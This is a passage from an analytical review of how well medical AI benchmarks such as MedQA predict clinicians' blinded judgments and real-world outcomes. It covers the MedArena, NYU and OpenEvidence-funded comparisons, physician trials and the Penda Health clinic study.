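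### Wide gaps and close contests

The range of models in a study also affects how well the rankings agree. Models from the GPT family supplied 52% of Kim and Yoon's evaluations, and many tasks probably included both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Almost any test ranks GPT-4 higher. If half of all pairs were this easy and MedQA ranked all of them correctly, its 76% agreement overall would imply only 52% on the rest. If a quarter were easy, the rest would be at 68%. Kim and Yoon don't report how agreement changes with the gap between models, so the share of easy pairs is unknown.

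*Medmarks* shows the same effect on a small scale. Adding the two weakest models in the table to the other eight raises agreement from 43% to 58% of pairs and the rank correlation from −0.14 to 0.24, although the tests and the order of the leading models stay the same.

A Nature Medicine study of three general models and two clinical tools found much closer agreement. On 500 MedQA questions, Gemini scored 97.4%, GPT 94.2%, Claude 90.2%, OpenEvidence 89.6% and UpToDate's AI tool 88.4%, according to TechTarget. EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* reports the same order on HealthBench, except that GPT (88.0%) outscored Gemini (79.3%). Nine of the ten pairs of systems therefore rank the same way on both benchmarks, but six of those nine compare a general model with a clinical tool.

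MedQA also gave a poor idea of the distances. Claude was only three questions ahead of OpenEvidence on MedQA, but it led by 77.0% to 62.6% on HealthBench. A hospital that looked only at the exam would have considered them equals. (HealthBench is OpenAI's test, which may have helped GPT, but that wouldn't explain Claude's lead.)

The leading models of late 2026 are even closer together. According to TechTarget, OpenEvidence's own comparison put its Darwin model first on MedQA, MedXpertQA, HealthBench Professional and NOHARM. But the other three models were too close together on MedQA to rank. Noise aside, if today's leaders had a fifth of the spread of the models in Kim and Yoon's tasks, the underlying correlation of 0.73 would shrink to about 0.21. Ranking by MedQA would then put 57% of pairs in the right order, only slightly better than the 50% expected by chance.

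## Blinded comparisons on clinicians' own questions

Many of the outside measures that researchers have compared with MedQA scores are themselves exams. A better measure is how clinicians judge answers to their own questions without knowing which system wrote each one. Three research groups have collected such judgments. Two of them compared OpenEvidence with general-purpose models in the first half of 2026 and got opposite results.

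### Votes from the clinicians who asked

On the *MedArena* website, a clinician types a question and receives answers from two randomly chosen models, whose names stay hidden. The clinician can ask follow-up questions before voting for one answer, calling a tie or rejecting both. By November 1, 2025, 357 clinicians had cast 1,571 votes on 12 models. The site verifies the credentials of American clinicians but not those of clinicians abroad.

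The clinician who asked the question also votes on the answers, so they know the case and what they wanted to find out, which an outside rater has to guess. But clinicians often ask because they don't know the answer, so a persuasive wrong answer can win. The median vote took 55 seconds, which leaves little time to check the answers.

MedArena turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each AI system a rating R and assumes that the chance of one beating another depends only on the difference between their ratings. On the scale that chatbot leaderboards usually use,

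P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

OpenAI's reasoning model o1 has the top score on the Vals AI leaderboard for MedQA, but on MedArena it came seventh of the ten models with enough votes to be ranked. Its MedArena rating is 981, while OpenAI's GPT-4o has 1103, so GPT-4o should win about 67% of the contests between them that don't end in a tie. The 95% confidence intervals of the two ratings don't overlap, so the gap is probably real.

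Five of the ten models also answered the 68 original MedQA questions in Bedi's experiment on missing answers. Their scores on those questions matched the order of the clinicians' votes for only five of the ten pairs of these models, which is no better than chance. This is weak evidence against MedQA, because there were so few questions and two of the models had nearly equal ratings (992 and 989), but it is consistent with the result for o1.

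Clinicians could have preferred GPT-4o's answers for how they looked. To test this, the researchers added answer length, headers, lists, bold text and citations to the statistical model. Bold text made an answer more likely to be preferred, lists made it less likely, and the other three had no clear effect. Ratings with and without this adjustment correlated at 0.96, and GPT-4o stayed more than 100 points ahead of o1, so formatting explains little of its lead.

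Clinicians gave a reason for only 153 of their votes. About a third of these reasons concerned depth and detail, and about a fifth concerned accuracy. According to the paper's abstract, clarity of presentation also came up more often than accuracy, but in its results section accuracy ranks second. A preference for detail can be a medical judgment. For example, one voter preferred an answer because it covered what to do if the patient had psoriasis, and omitting that point would have made the answer medically worse.

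The ratings are inconsistent in places. The top model, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, is rated 1110 in the text, 1128 in the main table and 1139 in a supplementary table. The text places Gemini 2.5 Pro second, but neither table lists it. These discrepancies make the top places uncertain, but they don't affect the comparison between GPT-4o and o1, which are far apart in both tables. A bigger limitation is that the models in the tables are from early 2025 or before, so the ranking doesn't help in choosing a current model.

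The researchers count a third of the queries as similar to the factual recall that MedQA tests. This probably understates the overlap, because nearly all MedQA questions describe a patient, as did about a fifth of MedArena's queries. One described a healthy 50-year-old with a first seizure and asked for the next step in the workup, which could be a MedQA question with the options removed. MedQA has nothing like the requests for patient letters and note templates, or the roughly 20% of conversations in which the clinician replied to the model before voting.

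### General models ahead of the clinical tools

MedArena requires an API, a connection through which a program can send questions automatically, so it left out OpenEvidence. *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) compared OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI with GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 500 questions from MedQA and 500 from HealthBench, OpenAI's rubric-graded test. Without an API, the team at NYU Langone Health, a New York hospital system, typed the questions into OpenEvidence's website by hand.

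The study changed substantially before Nature Medicine published it in June 2026. The journal's *Peer Review File* shows that one reviewer saw "epistemic circularity" in the HealthBench results, because OpenAI had made the test, the judge and one of the leading models. The reviewer also objected that the models might have been trained on both benchmarks and that no physician had graded the answers blind. The editor asked for a blinded evaluation by clinicians.

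In response, the team switched to newer general models and replaced the single judge with a panel of three. They also added 100 queries that clinicians had typed into NYU's private version of GPT during routine care. Twelve physicians scored the answers from 1 to 4 for correctness, completeness, safety and clarity, with three raters per answer. As a baseline, the team included Google's AI Overview, the summary shown above ordinary search results.

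The table sets the physicians' scores beside the results on the two benchmarks.

| System | MedQA | HealthBench | Real queries (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4% | 79.3% | 3.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.2% | 88.0% | 3.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.2% | 77.0% | 3.52 |
| Google AI Overview | not tested | not tested | 3.27 |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6% | 62.6% | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4% | lowest of the five | 3.17 |

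The five systems tested on MedQA rank in the same order on the real queries as on MedQA. This is the most favorable result for MedQA as a proxy in any of the blinded comparisons.

It rests mostly on the contrast between the general models and the clinical tools, though. On the real queries, the only statistically significant differences were between a general model and one of the other three systems. The physicians therefore confirmed that the general models did better than the two clinical tools, but not the order within either group. Two unrelated tests would pick the same top three of five systems one time in ten.

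The gaps between the models' scores also differ between MedQA and the real queries. GPT answered 20 more MedQA questions correctly than Claude but scored only 0.02 points higher on the real queries. Claude answered just three more MedQA questions correctly than OpenEvidence but scored 0.28 points higher on the real queries.

The MedQA and HealthBench columns also compare versions from different dates. The researchers collected the clinical tools' benchmark answers in September and November 2025 and the general models' in February 2026. They collected all the answers to the real queries in February 2026, so that column is the fairest comparison.

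#### Reliability and faults

The raters often gave the same answer different scores. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was only 0.10 to 0.20, partly because most scores were close together. Between 89% and 95% of pairs of scores were within a point of each other. The average of many noisy scores can still be stable, and the raters agreed much more about the systems overall. All 12 ranked the general models above the clinical tools.

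UpToDate refused to answer 19 of the 100 queries, whereas each general model refused one to three. If the raters gave every refusal the minimum score, UpToDate's 81 answers averaged about 3.68, level with Gemini's. Its low score may then be due to its refusals rather than the quality of its answers. Whether refusing this often is a fault depends on whether the doctor has another source to consult.

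OpenEvidence did worst on clarity, averaging 2.84. Vishwanath and colleagues concluded that its weakness was communication rather than knowledge, but their data only partly support this. The researchers later sorted raters' optional notes on low-scoring answers by type of fault. OpenEvidence's answers drew 13 complaints of disorganization, compared with at most three for any general model. They also drew 12 complaints about missing safety-critical information, compared with at most four. Complaints of factual error were rare, with four for OpenEvidence and three each for GPT and Claude.

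The two faults may be linked, because some raters may have overlooked a warning in a badly organized answer. The notes were optional, so the counts are rough. When the researchers asked directly whether an answer was harmful or contained made-up information, they found no significant difference between the systems.

### OpenEvidence ahead of the general models

The NYU paper came out on June 12, 2026. Three days later, OpenEvidence approached another group of researchers about a new comparison, according to *Clinical chatbots are taking medicine by storm. Should doctors trust them?* (Palmer, 2026), an article for the health news site STAT. The company started emailing surveys to physicians on June 16. Feng and colleagues published the results as a preprint less than two weeks after OpenEvidence first approached the researchers.

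The Real-POCQi benchmark has 620 queries that physicians sent to OpenEvidence between June 7 and 14. In each comparison, a physician in the matching specialty saw answers to a query from two of four systems: OpenEvidence, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8. On each of five axes, the physician said which answer was better and by how much, or that the two were about equal. In total, 149 physicians made 1,156 comparisons. Two-thirds of the physicians saw only the text, and the rest also saw the citations.

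The main result is a win difference:

win difference = (wins − losses) / all comparisons

When the physicians compared OpenEvidence with GPT-5.5 for accuracy, they preferred OpenEvidence 45.0% of the time and GPT-5.5 14.7% of the time, and called the rest equal. That is a win difference of about 30 points. The table gives each system's average against the other three, for physicians who saw only the text. The last column shows how OpenEvidence did when the same panel judged a sample of HealthBench questions.

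| Axis | OpenEvidence | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | OpenEvidence on HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 24.7 | −2.1 | −1.5 | −21.1 | 14.1 |
| Clinical utility | 29.6 | 3.5 | −13.7 | −19.4 | 24.7 |
| Source quality | 38.8 | −2.7 | −14.1 | −22.1 | 27.6 |
| Verifiability | 26.2 | 0.5 | −8.6 | −18.0 | 25.3 |
| Completeness | 30.9 | 3.1 | −3.8 | −30.2 | 18.8 |

OpenEvidence came first on every axis, and chance is very unlikely to explain this. However, its lead in accuracy consists mostly of mild preferences. The lead fell from 24.7 points to 9.6 when Feng and colleagues counted only the ratings of "much better".

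Answer length also mattered a lot. Every system did better on accuracy when its answer was longer, and GPT-5.5's answer was shorter in 83% of its comparisons. OpenEvidence led on accuracy by 35.9 points when its answer was longer and by 17.2 when it was shorter. Length can't explain why OpenEvidence beat Gemini and Claude, whose answers were about as long. It may well explain why GPT-5.5 came last, since GPT-5.5 won about as often as it lost on accuracy in the few comparisons where it wrote more.

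Raters may prefer longer answers because they contain more correct medical information or because they look more thorough, and the ratings alone don't show which. MedArena found no clear effect of length after adjusting for other aspects of style, so the preference for longer answers may vary with the raters or the task.

#### Who answered the survey

OpenEvidence emailed 12,000 physicians, of whom 214 (1.8%) responded and 149 completed the evaluation. The company also supplied the queries, helped plan the data collection and paid the physicians. None of the researchers work for the company, and Feng analyzed the ratings without knowing which system was which. Two other authors, Patel and Jena, worked with OpenEvidence employees on the JAMA study of the company's query log.

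A low response rate biases the result only if the people who respond have different preferences from those who don't. Physicians who like OpenEvidence may be more willing to answer its emails, and those with an account did respond more often (2.4%) than those without one (1.3%). But Feng and colleagues recruited the two groups separately, and both favored OpenEvidence. Its accuracy lead was 22.6 points among physicians without an account and 33.8 points among those with one. Loyalty to the company is therefore unlikely to explain the whole lead, although it may explain some of it.

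Blinding may have worked less well for physicians who saw the citations, because each system cites sources in its own way. OpenEvidence led in verifiability by 59.7 points in that group and by 26.2 points among physicians who saw only the text. Some of the difference must be legitimate, since good references make an answer easier to verify, but the text-only results are safer to quote.

As at NYU, individual ratings were noisy. Weighted kappa, another measure of agreement beyond chance, ranged from 0.23 to 0.38 on four axes and was 0.09 for verifiability. The paper overstates the agreement when it describes the four higher values as "moderate to high".

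### Language models as judges of the same answers

Feng and colleagues also asked GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 to judge the same pairs of answers on the same five axes. They compared each judge's ranking with the physicians' ranking using Kendall's tau, which depends on how many pairs of systems are in the same order in both rankings. The second column of figures is calculated from the first.

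| Judge | Average tau | Pairs in the physicians' order |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.467 | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.267 | 63% |
| All three as a jury | −0.067 | 47% |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.200 | 40% |

These figures somewhat understate the judges' performance. The physicians placed Claude and Gemini within a point of each other on accuracy, so a judge that ranked them in the opposite order would lose credit for that pair without being clearly wrong. Still, a jury that does no better than chance is a poor substitute for specialists. GPT-5.5 rated its own answers far more favorably than the physicians did, especially for accuracy and clinical utility.

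According to the paper, the judges generally agreed with the physicians about the best system, but this can't be true on every axis. Four systems form six pairs, and a judge that ranks the physicians' top choice first gets at least three of them right, so its tau can't be negative. GPT-5.5 and the jury each had a negative tau on at least one axis, so each must have picked a different winner there.

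These results cast some doubt on the HealthBench scores in the NYU study. The three judges, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, were also the three general models under test. Majority voting reduces the risk of bias, since no model's vote was enough to earn it a point, but none of the clinical tools served as a judge.

But biased judges are unlikely to explain all of OpenEvidence's low HealthBench score. In Feng's study, LLM judges mostly ranked OpenEvidence first when they compared whole answers. The NYU judges checked answers against HealthBench's written criteria, so the criteria may have lowered OpenEvidence's score. Kucharski quotes the company's complaint that one of its answers scored 20% worse because it lacked a particular email header.

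### Why the two studies disagree

In each study, the queries came from the kind of system that won. NYU's clinicians had typed their queries into a version of GPT, and Feng's queries came from OpenEvidence. Doctors may choose a tool that suits the question. In *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026), Adam Rodman, a physician who directs AI programs at the Shapiro Center and took part in neither study, says he uses OpenEvidence to look up details such as drug doses and a general model for a second opinion on a tricky case. If other doctors do the same, each study tested the systems on questions that favored the winner.

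Eric Oermann, the NYU study's senior author, told Palmer that his hospital's queries tended to be short and that those in Feng's study were far longer. But a random sample of 20 queries in Feng's paper averages about 14 words, and the longest has about 30. The two sets of queries may differ more in subject than in length.

Question source probably isn't the main reason the results conflict, because both groups used HealthBench and still got conflicting results. At NYU, the general models were well ahead. When Feng's physicians compared answers to HealthBench questions, OpenEvidence led on all five axes. Its lead in accuracy was smaller than on its own users' queries, so question source may have had some effect, but the confidence interval runs from 3 to 25 points and the difference could be due to chance.

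The raters and the grading may have affected the results. According to Feng, the 12 raters all came from NYU and judged answers for every specialty. A cardiologist is more likely than a surgeon to notice an outdated recommendation in an answer about heart failure. Familiarity with the tools may also have pushed the ratings in opposite directions, since NYU gives its clinicians a version of GPT and about half of Feng's raters had OpenEvidence accounts.

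The two groups also scored different qualities. Two of Feng's five axes concern sources, which the NYU raters did not score, and only the NYU raters scored clarity, OpenEvidence's weakest point. Still, both groups rated correctness and completeness, and OpenEvidence led on both in Feng's study. The difference in qualities scored can therefore explain the size of the gaps better than it can explain the reversal.

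Pairwise comparison may also magnify small differences. If one system's answers are slightly better nearly every time, it will win most comparisons, though the NYU raters might give both systems' answers a 4. That could turn a small lead into a large one but wouldn't change which system is ahead.

#### Versions, websites and prompts

Updates to the general models can't fully explain the reversal, because both studies tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, which beat OpenEvidence in February and lost to it in June. OpenEvidence may have improved in between, but it doesn't publish version numbers, so outsiders can't check.

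How researchers access a system also matters. The NYU team used OpenEvidence's website, while Feng's group used an API. In the July 2026 version of their NOHARM study, Wu and colleagues tested some clinical tools both ways. The answers they collected by hand from the websites scored lower in every case, although the two rounds of testing were some weeks apart. If websites do give worse answers than APIs, the NYU study underestimated OpenEvidence's capabilities, but its results were closer to what doctors using the website receive.

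Prompts can also shift the comparison. Feng's group sent the general models each query with little instruction, as a doctor might. Wu and colleagues found that a prompt encouraging complete recommendations improved the general models' answers and worsened the clinical tools' answers. A hospital that writes good instructions for a general model could therefore narrow the gap Feng's group measured.

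#### A third comparison

NOHARM helps somewhat in deciding between the two studies, since its cases also come from doctors' real questions. Its July version adds clinical tools from OpenEvidence, Doximity, Amboss and Glass Health. According to Palmer, the tools' recommendations had the potential for severe harm in 2.9% to 5.4% of cases, compared with 8.9% to 24.6% for the general models. As a group, the clinical tools did better than the four best general models whichever prompt the researchers used.

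This agrees with Feng's result and comes from researchers who did not rely on OpenEvidence to recruit their raters, so Feng's study is harder to dismiss as a product of the company's involvement. But the NOHARM cases are written consultations with information from the patient's record, which are longer than most typed queries, and more than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. Such a test rewards thorough answers, and a doctor who wants one fact quickly might still prefer another system.

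The cleanest way to settle the dispute would be to have both panels of physicians rate the same answers to both sets of queries. If each panel still preferred its original winner on both sets, the disagreement would come from the raters or the grading. If the preference changed with the queries, the disagreement would come from the source of the queries. Feng and colleagues have released their questions, answers and ratings, so half of this experiment is already possible.

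#### What the dispute means for MedQA

MedQA scores matched the physicians' ranking exactly in the NYU study but poorly in Feng's. In the NYU team's MedQA results, OpenEvidence scored below all three general models and GPT scored above Claude, whereas Feng's physicians ranked OpenEvidence above all three and Claude above GPT. This is an imperfect test of MedQA, because Feng and colleagues did not run the exam and OpenEvidence, GPT and Claude had all changed between the two studies.

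Newer MedQA scores would probably look different. OpenEvidence criticized the NYU study in June for using MedQA, and in September it announced that its new Darwin model had a perfect score on the exam, as Bruce reported. That score would put an OpenEvidence model first on MedQA as well, but Feng's physicians judged a different system.

### The companies' objections

OpenEvidence accused the NYU team of using contaminated benchmarks. Its founder, Daniel Nadler, told Palmer that the company had chosen not to train on the test questions. Contamination is a reasonable concern for MedQA and HealthBench, but it can't easily explain the result on the 100 NYU queries, which were private.

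The company objects that the researchers did not explain how they selected those queries, and that NYU was developing its own medical model. The paper's supplement includes only sample questions and the scoring guide, so outsiders can't check whether the selection was fair. On this point Feng's study is better evidence, even though a company with an interest in the outcome supplied the queries.

Spichak reports that OpenEvidence also alleged an undisclosed conflict of interest and asked the journal to retract the paper. The company said the researchers had asked for access to its API for an in-house product, and that the paper appeared after the company refused. The NYU team submitted the paper on December 1, 2025, more than six months before publication. Without the date of the access request, the submission date neither supports nor refutes the allegation. Oermann said the authors had made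 the required disclosures and stood by the study.

Wolters Kluwer Health, which owns UpToDate, called the sample limited and impossible to reproduce, and said the study lacked a rigorous clinical standard for judging answers. Its chief medical officer, Peter Bonis, also told Palmer that LLM judges "tend to reward family resemblance". GPT-5.5 favored its own answers in Feng's data, which partly supports his claim. His objection doesn't apply to the physicians' scores, which one of the journal's reviewers had already argued should be the main evidence. Vishwanath and colleagues agreed in the final paper.

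MedArena also has a commercial tie. One of its authors, Jeff Tangney, is the chief executive of Doximity, which sells a clinical chatbot that competes with OpenEvidence. This is unlikely to have affected the ranking, because MedArena tested neither company's product.

### Real queries after selection and rewriting

Feng and colleagues excluded follow-up messages, requests for documentation, queries in other languages, and any that might identify a patient. From the rest, they drew 100 queries in each of 36 specialties, half with information about a patient and half without. Specialties that send few queries therefore contributed as many as those that send more. This helps in comparing systems across medicine, but the average no longer represents an ordinary day's queries.

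Claude Opus 4.6 then rewrote every query, with instructions to keep the meaning, difficulty and format and to change only very minor details. All but one of the 20 published samples are complete, correctly spelled sentences, whereas the queries in MedArena, which appear in clinicians' own wording, include "bipolar 8" and "Fgfr3 inactivation disease". Either OpenEvidence's users write more carefully than MedArena's or the rewriting tidied their queries.

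Tidying the questions could hide an important difference between systems, which is how well they interpret a doctor's shorthand. The doctor of the woman with low potassium might type "k 2.9 on chlorthalidone stop or just replace, ok to switch to losartan". A tidied version might ask whether a patient with a potassium of 2.9 on chlorthalidone should stop the drug or take potassium, and whether losartan is a suitable replacement. It still leaves out her kidney function, but the system no longer has to work out what the doctor means.

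Several of the 20 published samples ask for a single fact. One asks what size separates a lung nodule from a mass, and another asks which liver enzyme tends to rise with the cancer drug nab-paclitaxel. An exam writer could turn either into a multiple-choice question and lose almost nothing. None of the 20 gives a patient's age or full list of medications. For questions like these, the main difference from MedQA is how people judge the answers.

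The other two sets are narrower. NYU's has 100 queries from one hospital system, and MedArena asks its users not to enter identifiable patient information. MedArena includes follow-ups and documentation, but a clinician who visits a site to compare chatbots may type a question to test them, not one that came up during care. One query in its published examples begins "Your patient needs to start anticoagulation after a stroke 3 days ago", which sounds more like an exam question than a request for help.

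## Trials and error reports from actual use

Researchers can measure how a model's answers affect decisions by giving people the model to work with and scoring the decisions they make. Rating the answers alone doesn't show this, because a doctor may skip the useful line, disbelieve it, or already know it.

### Physicians with GPT-4

In 2024, Goh and colleagues published *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, a randomized trial with 50 physicians. Both groups could use conventional resources, and one could also use GPT-4. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, each physician had an hour for up to six vignettes, and had to propose diagnoses, list the findings for and against them, and choose the next tests.

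*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, describes a trial in which one group of physicians answered vignettes with GPT-4 and another without it. Their median scores were 76% and 74%, respectively, while GPT-4 alone scored 92% on the same vignettes. The adjusted difference between the groups was 2 points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8), which rules out a large benefit but not a modest one.

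Goh and colleagues suggested that the physicians had prompted the model badly, stuck with their first idea, or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted it. The trial didn't test any of these explanations.

Goh's group ran a second trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, on decisions about patient care. It had 92 physicians and five cases, and an expert panel agreed on the scoring rubrics. This time the physicians with GPT-4 scored higher than those without it. Both trials used GPT-4, so the benefit of a model may depend on the task as much as on the model.

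### Physicians with GPT-5.4

The most recent physician trial is part of the July 2026 version of NOHARM, the benchmark of harmful advice. Wu and colleagues recruited 101 fully trained generalist physicians across the United States, about half from academic medical centers. Each physician wrote plans for six of the benchmark's cases: two without AI, two with a GPT-5.4 chat window, and two with anything they liked. The order varied between physicians.

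The main score combines precision, the share of a plan's recommendations that experts considered appropriate, with recall, the share of the appropriate actions that the plan includes:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Both shares weight each action by its potential harm. An action with moderate potential harm counts 8 times as much as one with mild potential harm, and an action with severe potential harm counts 24 times as much. The next table applies the formula to the woman with low potassium, using an invented rubric and two invented plans.

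| Appropriate action | Weight | Physician's plan | Model's plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give potassium | 24 | yes | yes |
| Replace chlorthalidone | 8 | yes | no |
| Check kidney function | 8 | no | yes |
| Repeat the potassium test | 8 | no | yes |
| Recall | | 32/48 | 40/48 |
| F1 (precision is 1 for both) | | 0.80 | 0.91 |

If the physician had read the model's plan and added its two extra actions, the combined plan would have scored 1.

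In the trial, physicians scored higher when they were allowed to use AI, but the gain was modest, and they still scored below many AI systems working alone. In the chat transcripts, GPT-5.4 often suggested appropriate actions that the physicians then left out of their plans. If they had added all of its suggestions, their plans would have scored higher than both their actual plans and GPT-5.4's.

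Only 72 of the 101 physicians sent the model any messages, and they averaged 1.8 exchanges per case when they did. Physicians who used it did better than those who didn't, but they may also have been better doctors or had easier cases. Sending more messages made no clear difference.

Part of the gap between physicians and models probably comes from what each writes down. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the automatic grader was strict and often counted an action as missing if a plan only implied it. Many of the omissions were in counseling and follow-up, which a doctor might do without writing them down. A model that spells everything out has an advantage under this grading that it might not have in a clinic.

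AI may have helped in 2026 and not in 2024 because GPT-5.4 is better than GPT-4, although GPT-4 also helped in the second of Goh's trials, which had similar tasks. The physicians may also have been more used to chatbots by 2026, as 47 of the 101 said they used AI often or daily. Wu's trial did not include an older model, so it can't separate these explanations.

In a July press release, OpenEvidence (2026) publicized the study as evidence that physicians prefer its tool to other chatbots. That claim concerns the cases in which physicians could choose any resource. Wu and colleagues report that only some of the tools chosen were associated with better plans. They made this comparison after the fact, and physicians could use several tools on one case, so it doesn't isolate the effect of any one tool. How often physicians choose a tool also doesn't measure how much it helps them.

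### MedQA and conversations with the public

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) compared MedQA scores directly with results in actual use. The 1,298 participants were British adults, not clinicians. Raman and colleagues used this patient study as their example.

Participants read one or two of ten medical scenarios and imagined facing them at home. They had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose a course of action on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Three groups each used a different model, and a control group used whatever sources they normally would, mostly internet searches or their own knowledge. Each group gave 600 responses.

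| | Relevant condition named, model alone | Right action, model alone | Relevant condition mentioned in conversation | Relevant conditions listed per participant (95% CI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 64.7% | 65.7% | 0.42–0.54 |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 48.8% | 67.0% | 0.39–0.50 |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 55.5% | 73.2% | 0.34–0.43 |
| Control group | | | | 0.55–0.67 |

Participants who were given a model named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time. The control group's odds of doing so were 1.76 times as high, which implies that the control group succeeded a little under half the time. The groups chose the right action about equally often.

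Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that 16 began with an incomplete description of the symptoms, though in seven of those the participant added details later. The models also gave inconsistent advice. Two people described the symptoms of a brain hemorrhage in very similar words, but one was correctly told to get emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

Information was also lost between the models' replies and the participants' final answers. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 possible conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were relevant. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions in their final answers, of which 38.7% were relevant, so they picked out the relevant suggestions only slightly better than chance.

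Doctors should do better at both steps, since they know which facts matter and can recognize an implausible diagnosis. But the physicians in Wu's trial also left out good suggestions, so medical training doesn't completely solve the second problem.

Bean and colleagues selected 236 MedQA questions about the conditions in the ten scenarios. For each scenario, they compared each model's accuracy on the related questions with its users' success, which gave 30 pairs of results. The model's MedQA score was higher than its users' score for naming conditions in all 30 pairs, and higher than their score for choosing an action in 26. In several pairs, the model scored above 80% while its users scored below 20%.

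The scores differ partly because participants had to name conditions without a list. A bigger problem for MedQA is that accuracy on the questions for a scenario was largely unrelated to how well people did in that scenario.

However, this result is mostly about scenarios and is only weak evidence about how models rank. It shows that users won't necessarily recognize a condition even if their model does well on MedQA questions about it. Testing whether models with higher overall MedQA scores are more useful would take many more than three models. The scores for single scenarios were also imprecise. Each was based on about 24 questions, which gives a typical standard error of around 8 points and would weaken any correlation.

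In the table, the order of the three models depends on the stage at which the researchers measured them. Command R+ named a relevant condition least often when it worked alone. It mentioned one most often in conversation, though its lead over the other two is small enough to be chance, and its users then listed the fewest relevant conditions.

Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with simulated users, which some conversational versions of exam cases use too. The simulated users did better than people, and their results correlated only weakly with people's.

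### An AI assistant in Kenyan clinics

None of these trials involved real patients. Penda Health, a company that runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, has tested an AI system during actual visits. Many of its patients see clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and often no senior colleague to consult.

An early version of AI Consult had a button that sent notes from the patient's record to GPT-4 with one of four ready-made prompts, according to *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*. A later version runs in the background and checks the notes as the clinician types, so unlike OpenEvidence or ChatGPT, it doesn't depend on the clinician realizing that there is something to ask.

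*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), published by OpenAI and Penda, was the first large study of the later version. It covered nearly 40,000 visits to 15 clinics, and clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, according to Devex's *Africa's AI health moment is here. The evidence says proceed carefully*. The effects are larger than one might expect after Goh's first trial, perhaps because the tool interrupted clinicians when it found a problem, without waiting for a prompt.

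*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Mateen, Denniston, Riley and colleagues, Nature Medicine, June 2026) reports a later randomized trial of whether patients did better when clinical officers used AI Consult. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 Penda clinics between April and July 2025, and assigned 52 clinical officers to work with AI Consult and 51 without it. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days.

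Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the AI group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the control group. After adjustment for differences between the groups, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 45% lower to 8% higher. At the control group's failure rate, that range is equivalent to between nine fewer and two more failures per 1,000 patients. The trial doesn't settle whether the tool helped, because the interval includes no effect and the adjustment reversed the direction of the small raw difference.

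Clinicians' decisions did improve. According to epocrates, a medical reference service, reviewers who didn't know which group a record came from found more complete notes, more appropriate diagnoses and sounder treatment plans in the AI group. Experts also judged more than 90% of 1,000 high-severity alerts to be safe and appropriate.

About 98% of patients avoided treatment failure anyway, so better decisions may not have changed the main outcome. Some benefits would also take longer than 14 days to appear. In NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026), the clinical officer Vyonne Njeri describes a four-month-old boy who seemed to have a cold. An alert about his fast heart rate prompted her to listen to his chest, and a specialist later confirmed a heart defect. Njeri said she would otherwise have sent him home. If she had, he might well have seemed fine 14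 days later.

The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* reports the investigators' caution that the results may not apply to richer countries, where the standard of care is already high. The effect could also differ for American physicians who type questions into a chatbot.

Marzyeh Ghassemi, a researcher at MIT, told Spichak that there is not enough evidence to claim that any of the tools those physicians use improves patient outcomes. Adam Rodman replied, in effect, that nobody expects such evidence from a reference work. His argument is fair for a tool that looks up drug doses but less convincing for one that advises on treatment, the subject of a third of physicians' queries to OpenEvidence.

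### Medication errors by OpenEvidence

Trials with a few hundred cases can easily miss rare but dangerous errors that people can find by examining individual answers. UW–Madison School of Pharmacy's *UW Researchers Flag Errors in Popular AI Clinical Tool* (2026) describes a paper by Jessica Bergsbaken and colleagues on OpenEvidence's answers about medications. The tool made dosing errors for a heart drug, including a dangerously high dose. When asked about managing a miscarriage, it summarized research that did not apply.

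The researchers reviewed the literature on OpenEvidence and ran specific drug queries, according to WHSLA's *Article of Interest* (2026), a post on a Wisconsin health librarians' blog. They did not randomly sample clinicians' questions, so their examples show that these errors occur but not how often. The examples also don't show that OpenEvidence is less safe than other systems, which might make the same mistakes or worse ones.

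Even a low rate of dangerous dosing errors would matter at the tool's scale. If one in every 100,000 answers gave a dangerous dose, 40 million queries a month would produce about 400 such answers. A test with 1,000 questions would probably turn up none at that rate.

A closed test could miss both kinds of error, no matter how many questions it has. A model can't recommend a dangerous dose that isn't among the options, and the scoring doesn't measure whether it misread a study.

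Checking that the citations exist doesn't solve the second problem either. Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties*, examined all 4,979 references that OpenEvidence gave in reply to 150 prompts. They confirmed no fabricated references and found three abstracts with attribution errors, but they did not test whether the references supported the tool's claims. The miscarriage answer could have passed this audit, which would not catch a real study of the wrong patients. The answers averaged 33 references each, so few doctors will have time to check them all.

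### Why trials rarely rank models

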